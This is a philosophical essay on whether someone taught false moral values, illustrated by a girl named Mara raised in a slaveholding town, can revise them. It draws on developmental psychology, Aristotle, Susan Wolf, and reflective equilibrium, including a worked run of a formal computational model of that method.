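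All of these results come from simulations rather than from watching children, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say their version is unlikely to be fully correct. The idea has some historical support. May describes how quickly Americans changed their attitudes toward gay people. Attitudes changed across age groups and religious denominations, so the cause can't have been mainly younger people replacing older ones. He thinks a larger factor was that people already loved and respected relatives and friends who later came out, and then had to make their views consistent. This looks like internal alignment. Slavery in Mara's town is different because no free family there will discover that its daughter is a slave, whereas any family might learn that its son is gay.

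Slavery itself fits the model less well. There was plenty of contact and affection between free and enslaved people in Twain's Hannibal. Twain recalled in his autobiography that he and the enslaved children he played with were "comrades, and yet not comrades". Some slaveholders kept their own children as slaves. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow for this, since people who believe that others rightly occupy a different place in the moral order can love one of them without conflict. There are also easier ways to remove a conflict once it appears. Mara could decide that the woman in the barn isn't like the others, or she could let herself care less about her. The paper gives Huck Finn as an example of internal alignment, which seems doubtful, since on Bennett's reading Huck's principles never change.

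Another limit is that nothing in the model makes impartial weights the correct ones. Internal alignment adjusts Mara's weights until they fit her feelings, so where they settle depends on whom she has happened to love or hate. She reaches the truth this way only if her feelings are a good guide to who matters.

### What the elders do not control

The elders choose the rules, the examples and most of the people Mara meets, but they do not choose what a burn feels like and cannot fully control whom she grows fond of. Mara disliked pain before anyone taught her V2, so she has some support for V2 apart from the elders' word, although disliking her own pain does not show that anyone else's matters. It is harder to say whether the elders control her wish to be consistent. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build that wish into their learners, but if real children have to learn it, the elders could teach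 Mara not to mind contradictions.

Developmental psychologists have studied whether children think some moral judgments hold regardless of authority. In 1980 Donna Weston and Elliot Turiel told children aged 5 to 11 about one school that let pupils take off their clothes and another that let them hit each other. Most thought the first school could make such a rule but the second could not. In *God's Word, Religious Rules, and Their Relation to Christian and Jewish Children's Concepts of Morality* (1993), Larry Nucci and Turiel asked children from religious communities about God's authority. Most said that working on the day of worship would be all right if God had made no rule against it. But most also said that stealing would be wrong even if God commanded it, and some protested that God would never command such a thing.

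These children were rejecting something like V3, with God in place of the elders. If Mara is like them, she already thinks some things would be wrong even if her elders approved of them. That belief would be useful, but it may not help her with V1. Her neighbors regard a runaway as stolen property, so a firm belief that stealing is wrong, whatever anyone says, would make her more willing to call the slave catchers.

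Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues objected in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007) that researchers had asked almost entirely about schoolyard harms, and they ran an online survey about other kinds. In one scenario, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor, either today or three hundred years ago, when whipping was common practice. In another, military instructors physically abuse trainees, with or without their superiors' permission. Many more people accepted the harm when custom or authority allowed it. Permission may have changed more than the rules in these cases, since a soldier who volunteers for a course he knows to be brutal has in some sense agreed to it. But the punishment of recaptured slaves was much more like an authorized whipping than a punch at school, so Mara might well think that her elders could permit such punishment but not hitting at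 school.

On Nichols's account, a child could come to see stealing as wrong everywhere simply because she never hears anyone disagree. She would then think stealing was wrong regardless of what any authority said, even though authorities had taught her that it was wrong.

Infants have had much less time to learn from anyone. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character bumped the climber up the hill and another bumped it down. Given a choice between the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Critics replied that the infants were drawn to whichever character appeared alongside the climber's bouncing. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) tested the two explanations against each other and found that the infants' preference depended on whether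 the climber gazed toward its goal rather than on whether it bounced. This favors the social explanation, since the gaze shows what the climber is trying to do.

Other laboratories have had trouble replicating the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by the ManyBabies network of infant laboratories, repeated the hill study and analyzed data from 567 infants in 37 laboratories. Of the infants who saw the helper and hinderer, 49 percent preferred the helper.

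The effect may still exist in a weaker form. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, tested infants over video calls with a different puppet show, in which a character loses a ball and others return it or take it away. Infants looked longer at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. Woo and colleagues suggest that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach, and that infants in the ManyBabies study, run soon after the COVID-19 lockdowns, may have been wary of unfamiliar experimenters. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after the large study failed, and Hamlin helped to run both the original experiment and this one. The evidence probably supports a small preference at most.

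Even a solid preference for helpers would not help Mara much. Woo and colleagues found that infants did not reliably judge a puppet that acted out of character just one time in five. Mara's neighbors are far more inconsistent, since they are kind to her and cruel to runaways. Untaught preferences can also be bad. Hamlin and other colleagues reported in 2013 that infants preferred individuals who harmed others unlike the infants. If this finding holds up better than the hill study did, some of the preferences Mara had before her upbringing favored V1.

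### Aristotle's requirement of good habits

So far Mara has learned false values, but her capacity for moral learning is intact. Aristotle thought that a bad upbringing could damage this capacity too. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (I.4), he says that students must already have good habits to benefit from lectures on what is noble and just. The lectures start from "the that", such as the fact that a particular act is just, and go on to "the because", which explains it. Students with good habits already know such facts or can easily learn them. In X.9 he adds that arguments can encourage young people of decent character but cannot move most people, who respond to fear rather than shame. Habit has to prepare a student's soul to enjoy and hate the right things, as a farmer prepares soil for seed. He thinks someone who lives by his passions will neither listen to an argument against them nor understand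 it.

Myles Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good*, reads these passages as an account of how people come to know moral facts. A child may believe on her parents' word that generous acts are noble. She learns it for herself by doing such acts until she takes pleasure in them for being noble. Burnyeat compares this to skiing. A person can believe that skiing is enjoyable because someone says so, but can only find out by doing it. On this reading, Aristotle's lectures are meant to explain to well-raised people what they already know, not to convert anyone who doesn't care.

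But Mara can practice V1 too. The first time she reports a runaway, she may feel sick. By the tenth, after many owners have thanked her, she may take pleasure in it, and she will think of it as pleasure in doing something noble. Practice can teach moral facts only if discovering that an act is noble differs from merely getting used to it, and Mara can't feel that difference. Once she has the wrong "that", any "because" she adds will explain something false.

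Still, Mara isn't one of the people Aristotle thought argument couldn't persuade in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.9, because they care nothing for what is noble and she cares a great deal. She feels shame, and she would listen to a lecture on justice and take notes. She also has at least one roughly true starting point in V2, except in the hard version of the case.

Aristotle's own case suggests that the requirement of a good upbringing can't be all or nothing. He argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, and he presumably thought his own upbringing was good enough for ethics. If it was, someone with good habits can still be badly wrong about slavery. If it wasn't, someone with a flawed upbringing can still learn a good deal about courage and friendship.

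### Is Mara a JoJo?

Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) gives the best-known modern case of an upbringing that seems to destroy the ability to learn better values. JoJo is the favorite son of Jo the First, a sadistic dictator of a small country. As a boy, he goes everywhere with his father, admires him and takes on his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this kind of person, he answers with an enthusiastic yes.

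Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible for what he does. She argues that responsibility requires sanity, which for her includes the ability to recognize right and wrong, and that his upbringing has left him without that ability. She says something similar about the slaveowners of the 1850s, whose false values may have been inevitable given the society they grew up in. So she might well put Mara in the same group.

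But lacking a good value is different from being unable to acquire it. In the hard version, Mara lacks the view that a slave's pain matters. The claim that she can't acquire it is much stronger, because it means that no argument, friendship or evening in a barn would ever give it to her. Wolf's description of JoJo is much better evidence that he lacks good values than that he can't acquire them. He endorses his values when he reflects on them, but Mara endorses V1 too, and JoJo is reflecting in a palace where disagreeing with him is dangerous.

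The model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues helps to separate lacking a value from being unable to learn it. A learner who gives no weight to people in general lacks the value, but she can acquire it if she grows fond of an outsider and adjusts her weights to match. A learner without internal alignment could love an outsider for decades and never adjust her weights. A learner who can't form attachments would have nothing to adjust them to. Neither of these last two can learn in this way, although an exemplar might still influence the one who lacks internal alignment.

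Upbringing probably can damage the capacity for attachment, but the clearest evidence concerns neglect. Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah followed young children in Romanian orphanages, many of whom had trouble forming attachments to anyone. Children the researchers placed with foster families did better, especially those placed early. JoJo's father, by contrast, doted on him, and Mara's parents love her. Teaching a child false values may restrict whom she is likely to love without damaging her ability to love.

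Derek Black, a neo-Nazi's heir who later left the movement, had a childhood much like JoJo's. One case can't show that everyone could change this much, and we rarely hear the stories of people who never leave such movements. But anyone who had judged Black at eighteen by upbringing and sincerity would have taken Black for a JoJo. Michele Moody-Adams (1994), in *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance*, raises a related doubt about whole societies. She argues that people who take part in their culture's wrongs have often chosen not to find out what they could have known, rather than being unable to know it. Twain's mother, for example, was able to weep for the enslaved boy Sandy, and her sympathy led her to defend his singing.

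In the original version of her case, Mara is plainly not JoJo, because she can already see that V1 clashes with V2. In the hard version she sees no clash, but she could still come to care about the woman in the barn and be left with a feeling that her values don't explain. She would be close to JoJo only if something more were true, for example if her elders had also taught her that pity for a slave is a temptation that good people feel and overcome. She would still feel the pity, but she would take it as a sign of weakness, and the stronger it was, the harder she would try to resist it.

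## Reflective equilibrium as a way to revise taught values

Mara can see that V1 and V2 clash, so she needs a way to decide which of them to change. Most moral philosophers do this by looking for a reflective equilibrium between judgments and principles. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun 2024) credits the idea to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who wanted to know what justifies rules of inference in logic. Rawls later named the method and brought it into ethics.

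Goodman's answer, which *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel, 2023) quotes at length, is circular, as he acknowledged, but he thought the circle harmless. People defend an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and they defend the rule by showing that it fits the inferences they accept. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. For example, a gambler who sees five heads in a row bets on tails because he thinks tails is due. He also believes that earlier tosses don't affect later ones, so once he notices the conflict, he will probably give up the inference and keep the rule. Goodman held that the resulting agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification either needs.

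In ethics, considered judgments take the place of accepted inferences. Any principle or judgment can be revised. As Knight explains, Rawls treated even convictions such as the wrongness of religious intolerance as only "provisional fixed points".

Reflective equilibrium leaves Mara a lot of freedom. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) lists four things a person can do when a principle clashes with an intuition about a case. Suppose Mara's principle is V1 and her intuition is that returning the woman with the baby would be wrong. She can ignore the intuition, put the case off until after the harvest, rewrite V1 to exempt mothers, or decide that this woman isn't the sort of runaway V1 covers. All four are ways of using the method, and in the paper's simulations even agents with the same starting point could end up in different places.

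### Which judgments go in

Rawls wanted people to start from considered judgments, not just any opinion. Someone who makes a considered judgment has to be calm, confident and without a personal stake, and also reasonably well informed.

These conditions exclude the slave catchers, who earn their living from V1, and the owners, but they don't exclude Mara. She owns nobody, is calm when she thinks about V1, and has no doubts about it. She is badly informed about slavery, which could be a reason to exclude her judgment, but she has no way of telling that she is. The conditions would keep V1 and exclude the best evidence she has, her reaction in the barn, because she was upset at the time and unsure what to make of it.

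Joseph Raz objected to the confidence requirement on related grounds. He argued that shaky judgments will probably be rejected during reflection, so there is no need to exclude them beforehand. Knight adds the example of someone with far-right views who feels a faint pull toward equality. On reflection, that person might have found principles to support the judgment, but the confidence requirement excludes it before reflection begins. This seems to be a strong reason to include Mara's hesitant judgments. David Lewis went further and included every opinion, firm or not.

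Other philosophers want a stricter filter that admits only justified beliefs, and V1 might well fail it. Knight reports that most defenders of the method reject this filter because they expect to work out what counts as justified through reflection.

### Describing an outlook and deciding what to believe

In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match her initial judgments and makes only small corrections to either. Even this can lead to surprising revisions. The encyclopedia entry that Knight's replaced gives the example of people who think rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Some of them change their minds when they notice that everybody ages but nobody changes race, so a rule about age, applied over whole lifetimes, need not treat anyone worse than anyone else.

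But a narrow equilibrium mostly describes how someone already thinks. Rawls compared finding it to finding the grammar behind a native speaker's sense of which sentences sound right. A linguist who works out the grammar doesn't then ask whether the speaker ought to have it. Similarly, a visitor from across the river could correctly identify the principles behind the judgments of Mara's town without having any reason to adopt them. But Mara has to ask whether she ought to hold these principles.

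Rawls recommended wide reflective equilibrium for that question. Mara would have to consider every principle that her judgments might plausibly fit, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories about people and society. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this. In practice she could compare a few leading alternatives, but even that would be hard in a town where only the preacher offers theories.

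One of his theories might be that slaves feel less pain than their owners do. If this were true, V1 and V2 would hardly conflict. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide method, required background theories to have some support apart from the judgments they are supposed to back up. If the preacher believes his theory only because returning runaways would otherwise be wrong, it adds nothing to the case for V1. Mara could apply this test without knowing any medicine if she could get the preacher to tell her his reasons.

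Philosophers who accept wide reflective equilibrium disagree about how much it should change people's moral views. Catherine Elgin presumes in favor of initial commitments but allows a person to give them up for good reason. Michael DePaul sees no need for such a presumption and allows something like a conversion, in which a person drops most of her old moral outlook. Rawls said only that a person's sense of justice might or might not change radically.

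### A formal model

All of this is rather vague about how much a person should change and when. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a model that a computer can run. It has the following parts:

- The pool is a fixed list of sentences on some topic, with the negation of each, and a fixed set of deductive links between them.
- The agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She never accepts a sentence together with its own negation, but her commitments can contradict each other in less obvious ways.
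- Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, which serve as principles. Its content is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves.

Three measures then say how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

- Account: A = 1 − (a/N)²
- Systematicity: S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²
- Faithfulness: F = 1 − (f/N)²

N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. The value of a is the sum of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for each sentence it implies on which the agent has no view. The number of principles is p, and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content, so any theory with a single principle has S = 1. An empty theory has S = 0. The number of initial commitments that the agent has given up is f, so new commitments do not reduce faithfulness.

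The total score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

- Z = αA × A + αS × S + αF × F

The agent starts with her initial commitments. She keeps them fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z. Then she keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats the two steps, breaking ties at random, until neither changes anything. The process always stops because every change raises Z, so she can never return to an earlier state, and a finite pool allows only finitely many states.

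An agent seeking reflective equilibrium tends to give up commitments that don't fit with the rest. In one of the paper's examples, an agent accepts three sentences that follow from a single principle and a fourth that contradicts one of those three. She ends up adopting the principle and rejecting the fourth sentence.

### Running the model on Mara

Mara's pool needs only four sentences: V1, V2, V3 and a restricted version of V2, "relieving our own people's pain is good", or V2-own for short. The restricted version has to be there from the start because the pool never grows. V2 also needs a fairly strong reading, on which an act that causes great pain isn't good. The fact that being returned causes a runaway great pain stays fixed in the background, as the model allows. The links are then:

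- V2 implies V2-own.
- V2 implies that V1 is false, because of the pain.
- V3 implies V1, because the elders call returning runaways good.
- V3 implies V2, because the elders call relieving pain good.

So V3 can't be true. The elders have called two incompatible things good. Mara has not noticed this and starts out accepting all four sentences.

In the first step she chooses a theory. No consistent theory can account for V3, or for V1 and V2 together, so every option misses at least two of her four commitments, and the highest possible score is A = 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75. She can reach it with V2 alone, or with V1 and V2-own as two separate principles. The single principle has S = 1 and the pair has S = 1 − (1/4)² = 0.94, so she adopts V2.

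In the second step, she decides what to do about V1 and V3, which her theory contradicts. The light weights in the table are the ones Beisbart and colleagues used in their examples: 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. The heavy weights swap the values for account and faithfulness.

| Mara's choice | A | F | Z, light faithfulness | Z, heavy faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
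| Keep V1 and V3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.975 |
| Give up one of them | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Give up both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.913 |

When faithfulness has little weight, Mara gives up both V1 and V3, and another round changes nothing. When it has a lot of weight, she keeps all four commitments alongside a theory that contradicts two of them. Another round changes nothing here either, but Beisbart and colleagues would not call the result a reflective equilibrium, since they require the theory and the commitments to be consistent. In general, she gives up both if account weighs more than three times as much as faithfulness, and neither if it weighs less than a third as much. In between, she gives up one of the two at random.

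The light run gets the right answer about V1, but for the slightly odd reason that V2 is one sentence, while V1 and V2-own are two. Suppose the pool also contained "whatever serves our own people is good", and this implied both V1 and V2-own. If Mara started with no view about it, the choice between it and V2 would be arbitrary. If she already accepted it, she would keep V1 and drop V2.

### When V2 gives way instead

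Now suppose Mara asks the elders about her problem, and they explain that by "relieving pain" they only ever meant their own people's pain. V3 then implies V1 and V2-own but no longer implies V2, so it is consistent again. As a theory, it misses only one of her four commitments, so A = 0.94, compared with 0.75 for V2. She adopts V3. If faithfulness has a low weight, she then gives up V2, because giving it up scores 0.994 and keeping it scores 0.978. If faithfulness has a high weight, the two scores are swapped and she keeps V2.

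Mara started with the same commitments as before, but a single remark from the elders reversed the result. She also lost V2 because she was willing to revise her values. If she had been more stubborn, she would still have the contradiction, but she would also still have V2, which she could one day use to correct V1.

She can resist the elders' explanation if she has other commitments that only V2 accounts for. Suppose she also thinks that giving water to a feverish slave is good, a matter the elders have never addressed. With the light weights, she first gives up V2 and makes this judgment a second principle alongside V3, as a kind of exception. In the next round she removes the exception because V3 is simpler without it. She then drops the judgment too, because dropping it scores 0.984 and keeping it scores 0.982. Keeping the judgment and V2 while giving up V1 and V3 would also have scored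 0.984, but the steps don't lead to that position. With two judgments of this kind, V2 scores highest in the first step, and she gives up V1 and V3.

In the hard version, Mara starts with V1, V2-own and V3, and has no view about V2. V3 accounts for everything she believes. She only has to add V3's implication that V2 is false, and adding a new commitment carries no penalty. A, S and F then all equal 1, which gives her a perfect score under any weights. No other version of Mara does as well. She could still leave this equilibrium if she started again with more judgments about slaves' pain, but with the light weights she would need three of them. With only two, she would end up discarding both.

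These runs all kept the fact about pain fixed. If it is just another sentence that Mara accepts, she has an easier way to resolve the conflict in the original version. V3 implies both V1 and V2, which can both be true if runaways don't suffer when the slave catchers return them. V3 then accounts for everything she accepts except the suffering, so when faithfulness has little weight, she keeps all her values and stops believing that the runaways suffer. To avoid this, she has to be surer of what she saw than of what the elders taught her, but the model can't represent that because it counts all commitments equally. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for single commitments would be easy to add.

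### Is the method too conservative?

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium only tidies up a person's starting views. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, and Mara's runs support this. The method can overturn low-level values such as V1, and even a higher-level value such as V3, which she had been using to judge the others. Account and systematicity drive these changes, and faithfulness limits them.

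In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tested the complaint on 11,250 simulated setups. He compared the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds a minimal set of principles behind the initial commitments, then fits the commitments to whatever those principles imply. The other drops a commitment at random if the commitments are inconsistent and otherwise changes nothing. He compared how far agents moved from their starting point, whether they got rid of inconsistencies, and how simple their principles were. The model did better than the conservative procedures for some weightings, generally those that gave account and systematicity a lot of weight.

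This is a fair answer to the complaint that the method can't move people very far. But the sentences in these simulations are bare symbols, so moving away from the starting point can't count as moving toward the truth. Mara moved both when she gave up V1 and when she gave up V2. The usual reason for faithfulness is that initial commitments have some credibility of their own, which is doubtful for V1. Lowering the weight on faithfulness doesn't solve this, because it lowers the protection for V2 by just as much. Removing the weight completely doesn't solve it either. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) left that setting out of their tests in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* because every theory with a single principle then scores perfectly, as long as the agent believes exactly what the theory implies.

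They ran 576,000 setups, with randomly generated pools and starting points, 36 combinations of weights and four variants of the model. In the original paper, 500 runs from random starting points reached the best possible score 95 percent of the time, and in three quarters of those cases the theory accounted for all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. Such an exact match was fairly rare across the larger range of setups, according to the later report's *Summary*, but the process still removed most inconsistencies. How well each variant did depended heavily on the pool, the starting point and the weights, and no variant was best overall.

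The report's *Introduction* also points out that nobody has given a reason for the squares in the formulas. In the two variants without them, if account outweighs faithfulness, the best states always have a theory that fits the commitments perfectly, and if faithfulness outweighs account, the agent keeps every initial commitment. Most of Mara's results stay the same without the squares. But in the run where she has one judgment about a feverish slave, she faces a coin toss between V2 and V3 instead of making that judgment an exception and then dropping it. Her view of slavery could therefore depend on whether a formula uses squares, which is uncomfortable and suggests not reading too much into close results like this one.

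Nobody could carry out these steps on a realistic problem anyway. Freivogel and Cacean mention a reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's paper on the trolley problem that uses 25 sentences. With that many sentences, an agent following the original rules would have to compare about 850 billion possible sets of commitments each time she revised her own. Two of the variants therefore let the agent change her view on only one sentence at a time. This is much closer to what people do, but it makes her more likely to get stuck in a state that small changes can't improve.

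The fixed pool is a more serious limit for someone like Mara. If the pool doesn't include "relieving anyone's pain is good", she can't arrive at it in the hard version, whatever her weights and however many slaves she pities. Wide reflective equilibrium is supposed to bring in such alternatives, but somebody has to think of them first. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents come across new cases as they go, which is closer to how Mara met the woman in the barn.

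## Whether coherence can repair a bad starting point

Mara got rid of V1 in some runs of the formal model and lost V2 in others, depending on what else she believed at the start. Critics think this shows a flaw in reflective equilibrium itself, which they describe with the programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out". Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, illustrate the complaint with a program that sorts whatever claims a user enters into a consistent set. If the user enters garbage, the program only makes the garbage consistent. Likewise, a committed racist who reflects on his views may end up with racist views that are more consistent.

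### Brandt's demand for initial credibility

The philosopher Richard Brandt gave the complaint its best-known form in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, quotes the central passage, which amounts to this argument:

- Reflective equilibrium supports a person's moral beliefs by making them fit together.
- Fit adds support only if some of the beliefs already have initial credibility, which is support that a belief has before, and apart from, its fit with other beliefs.
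- Firmly believing something does not give it initial credibility.
- Considered moral judgments have no other source of initial credibility. They don't report observations, for example.
- So reaching reflective equilibrium does not justify a person's moral beliefs.

Without initial credibility, Brandt thought, a person who makes her moral beliefs coherent is only choosing one "coherent set of fictions" over another.

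The premise about fit is hard to deny. C. I. Lewis compared beliefs that fit together to witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose a court has no idea whether a lamp was lit, and five witnesses who have never met all say it was. If each witness is right 60 percent of the time, the odds that the lamp was lit are about 7.6 to 1, which is 0.6/0.4 raised to the fifth power. If each is right half the time, the odds stay even, however many witnesses agree. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, their agreement makes the odds about 7.6 to 1 that the lamp was out.

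Mara's judgments about runaways may well be like the witnesses who are usually wrong. They also aren't independent, since most come from the elders. But she can't detect either problem from how well her judgments agree.

Norman Daniels objected to the contrast between moral judgments and observations. People trust what they see partly because they have theories about how eyes work, and they built those theories from earlier observations. He thought it unfair to demand a similar account of moral judgments before moral theory has had time to develop one. This is a fair reply to Brandt, but it gives Mara only the hope of such an account, and she already knows that she holds V1 because the elders taught it to her.

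Knight challenges the premise that firmly believing a claim gives it no credibility. He points out that nobody can rule out moral subjectivism, the view that believing a moral claim helps to make it true. If subjectivism might be correct, a claim that someone believes is slightly more likely to be true than an otherwise similar claim that nobody believes. Considered judgments may be a little more likely still to be true, because the person has first removed some distortions, which Knight assumes doesn't lead away from the truth. He grants that this evidence is weak, but weak evidence can settle a matter when there is no other evidence.

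This argument seems too weak to help Mara. She believes both V1 and V2, so it supports them equally. The assumption about distortions also looks doubtful in her case. Rawls's conditions exclude her reaction in the barn and everything the runaways think about V1, since they have a personal stake in it. Ellis and McBrayer report a similar complaint from critics, who ask whether members of racial minorities should leave out their judgments about racial equality.

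The initial credibility of Mara's starting commitments needs some source, but that source doesn't have to be a gut feeling. Brun (2013), in *Reflective Equilibrium Without Intuitions?*, accepts that reflective equilibrium presupposes initially credible commitments but denies that they have to be intuitions.

### Killing at random

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath took the problem further by imagining someone whose considered judgments include the view that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. She is calm when she thinks about it, she has nothing to gain, and her view doesn't change from year to year. She then carries out the method of reflective equilibrium without mistakes and still holds the judgment at the end.

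Kelly and McGrath object that her final view is unreasonable. Showing that it is false would not be enough to fault the method, because any method that starts from fallible evidence can lead to a false view. A detective who reasons well from planted evidence may accuse the wrong man. But if a person can follow the method perfectly and still hold unreasonable moral beliefs, then reasonable moral belief must require more than following it.

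A defender could reply that the case leaves out the woman's other values. If they are ordinary, nearly all of them conflict with her judgment about random killing, and she would presumably give it up. That is probably true, but it shows only that the method works for people whose values are mostly sound. She could keep the judgment if she held it more firmly than her other values, or if those values were strange enough to fit it, and Rawls's conditions exclude neither possibility.

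V1 is a less clear case, because everyone Mara trusts has vouched for it. An internalist might say that her belief is false but reasonable, like the detective's accusation, and that preserving it is no fault in reflective equilibrium. Srinivasan would presumably say that the belief has an excuse but no justification, as she says of Radha, the beaten wife who thinks she deserves it. But Mara goes on helping the slave catchers on either view. A method could avoid Kelly and McGrath's objection completely and still be of no use to her, because she needs a true belief about runaways, not just a reasonable one.

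Kelly and McGrath suggest starting only from judgments that the person is already justified in holding. This excludes the judgment that there is a duty to kill at random. But most of the justification then comes from whatever justified the remaining judgments, and reflective equilibrium only organizes them.

Mara faces a second problem, because she would have to know which of her judgments are justified. She thinks V1 is one of them, and it passes when she checks it against V3, the standard she has. She therefore can't reliably follow an instruction to start only from justified judgments. Externalists may be right that some of her judgments are justified whether or not she can identify them. If she happened to start from those, she might reason her way to knowledge, but she would have chosen them by luck, and externalism doesn't tell her how to find them.

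### Starting from what seems true

Knight agrees that coherence alone can't settle which moral beliefs are justified. He imagines two perfectly coherent sets of principles, judgments and background theories that contradict each other. Nothing in either set gives a reason to prefer it to the other. If someone considers both and accepts the first, it is justified for her simply because she believes it. Mara's outlook and a runaway's could be two such sets, so this defense needs some reason to think that believing a claim counts in its favor.

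Ellis and McBrayer propose that the method should start from all and only the beliefs that seem true to a person. They rely on phenomenal conservatism, a view associated with the philosopher Michael Huemer. It holds that a person has some justification for believing what seems true to her unless she has reason to doubt it. They find a similar idea in T. M. Scanlon's 2014 reply to the garbage objection. Scanlon conceded that the method depends on the claim that people have reason to believe what seems true to them when they think about it under the right conditions and see no reason for doubt.

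When two judgments conflict, how strongly each seems true also affects which one Mara keeps. Ellis and McBrayer suggest rating this strength between 0 and 1. If V1 is rated 0.8 and V2 0.6, and they fit equally well with her other beliefs, she gives up V2. If the strengths are equal too, the choice is arbitrary.

They anticipate the objection that garbage can seem fine to the person who believes it. They think this "doesn't go very far" except with skeptics, because it only asks for a justification of phenomenal conservatism, and every method runs out of justifications at some point. Even science, they argue, ultimately relies on how things seem to scientists. They also cite Catherine Elgin's argument that people have some reason to accept the beliefs they hold, because those beliefs don't generally frustrate their efforts.

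But a person can doubt Mara's judgments without being a skeptic about everyone's. Most people trust their own eyes but would distrust the eyes of someone who had been drinking all evening. We can likewise ask whether someone from Mara's town should trust how slavery seems to her, and a general defense of seemings doesn't answer that. Elgin's argument helps even less, because V1 has never frustrated Mara's efforts. It frustrates the efforts of the runaways, who don't decide whether to keep it.

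The proposal does improve on Rawls's conditions in one respect. Mara can now include her reaction in the barn, even if she was upset, because it seemed to her that returning the woman would be wrong. If it later seems to her that her upbringing has biased her, she can include that too. Ellis and McBrayer let her start from the views she has, which she needs to do, but they haven't shown that those views will improve.

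### Knobheads and Hedons

If people usually keep the stronger of two conflicting judgments, the result depends heavily on whether their stronger judgments are the better ones. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel made this point with two invented species. He assumed moral realism, so that both species could be wrong by a standard independent of their own.

The Knobheads are much like humans, except that bony knobs start to grow on their foreheads at the age of five. The knobs do nothing, but adults are very proud of them. About 5 percent of children never grow one, and the Knobheads kill those children. Some of their philosophers know of correct moral principles that imply they should stop. But the Knobheads are so sure the killing is right that they adjust the principles instead. They say that having a knob is the essence of a Knobhead's life, or that the knobless would use up resources meant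 for proper children.

The Hedons begin with better judgments and lose them. At first they think, as most humans do, that a real life with some suffering in it is better than a machine that keeps the brain in constant pleasure. On reflection, they find the theory that only pleasure matters so elegant that they give up this judgment, and eventually they agree to destroy their own species and turn the planet into a paradise for happy cows.

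The Knobheads hold a bad judgment too firmly and the Hedons hold a good one too loosely. Schwitzgebel concluded that reflective equilibrium works only if people's stronger commitments are normally their better ones. Otherwise reflection tends to move them away from the truth.

A corrupted environment can undermine this condition without teaching anybody anything new. Each sermon that repeats V1 makes it seem a little more obvious to Mara, even though she has heard the argument before. Her conviction in the barn was not reinforced in this way and was gone by Sunday. In the original version of her case, V2 may still outweigh V1, because she has felt pain herself and seen what happens to runaways. In the hard version, almost all her firm convictions favor V1, which puts her close to the Knobheads.

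### More room to change

One way to help the Knobheads would be to let them revise more freely. Knight defends what he calls a radical version of the method, based on DePaul's, which gives starting judgments no special protection. A person can build her own moral theory out of parts instead of accepting one whole. She must look at what people inside and outside her society believe and try to explain why they differ from her. She must also seek out experiences that might offset the biases in her upbringing. Knight's example is a white middle-class man who watches a film about the lives of black working-class women.

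This would improve Mara's prospects. If she went across the river, asked why people there reject V1 and spent more evenings with runaways, she would have much more to work with. But it answers the garbage objection by improving the inputs, which suggests that Brandt was right about the old ones. It also depends on her recognizing what she needs. Knight asks people to compensate for the biases they can detect, and Mara hasn't detected any. DePaul makes an exception for experiences that are, in a special sense, corrupting, and her elders would surely say that an evening in a barn with a runaway is one of them.

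Freer revision also makes the Hedons' problem more likely. If Mara may drop any judgment, however firmly she holds it, she may drop V2. A clever preacher with an elegant theory of natural ranks could talk her out of pitying anyone. As with the weight on faithfulness in the formal model, no level of freedom to revise is safe for everybody. A way to hold on to the right judgments would help.

Knight admits that some prejudices may survive even the fullest reflection and emerge with better arguments behind them. He says that little can be done in that case, and that every other method of justification in ethics has the same limit. *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium*, a dissertation that answers Brandt, takes the similar position that the method can't guarantee truth but no other method leads to rational moral beliefs. This may well give Mara a good reason to use the method,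 but it doesn't give her much reason to trust the result.

### How much has to be sound

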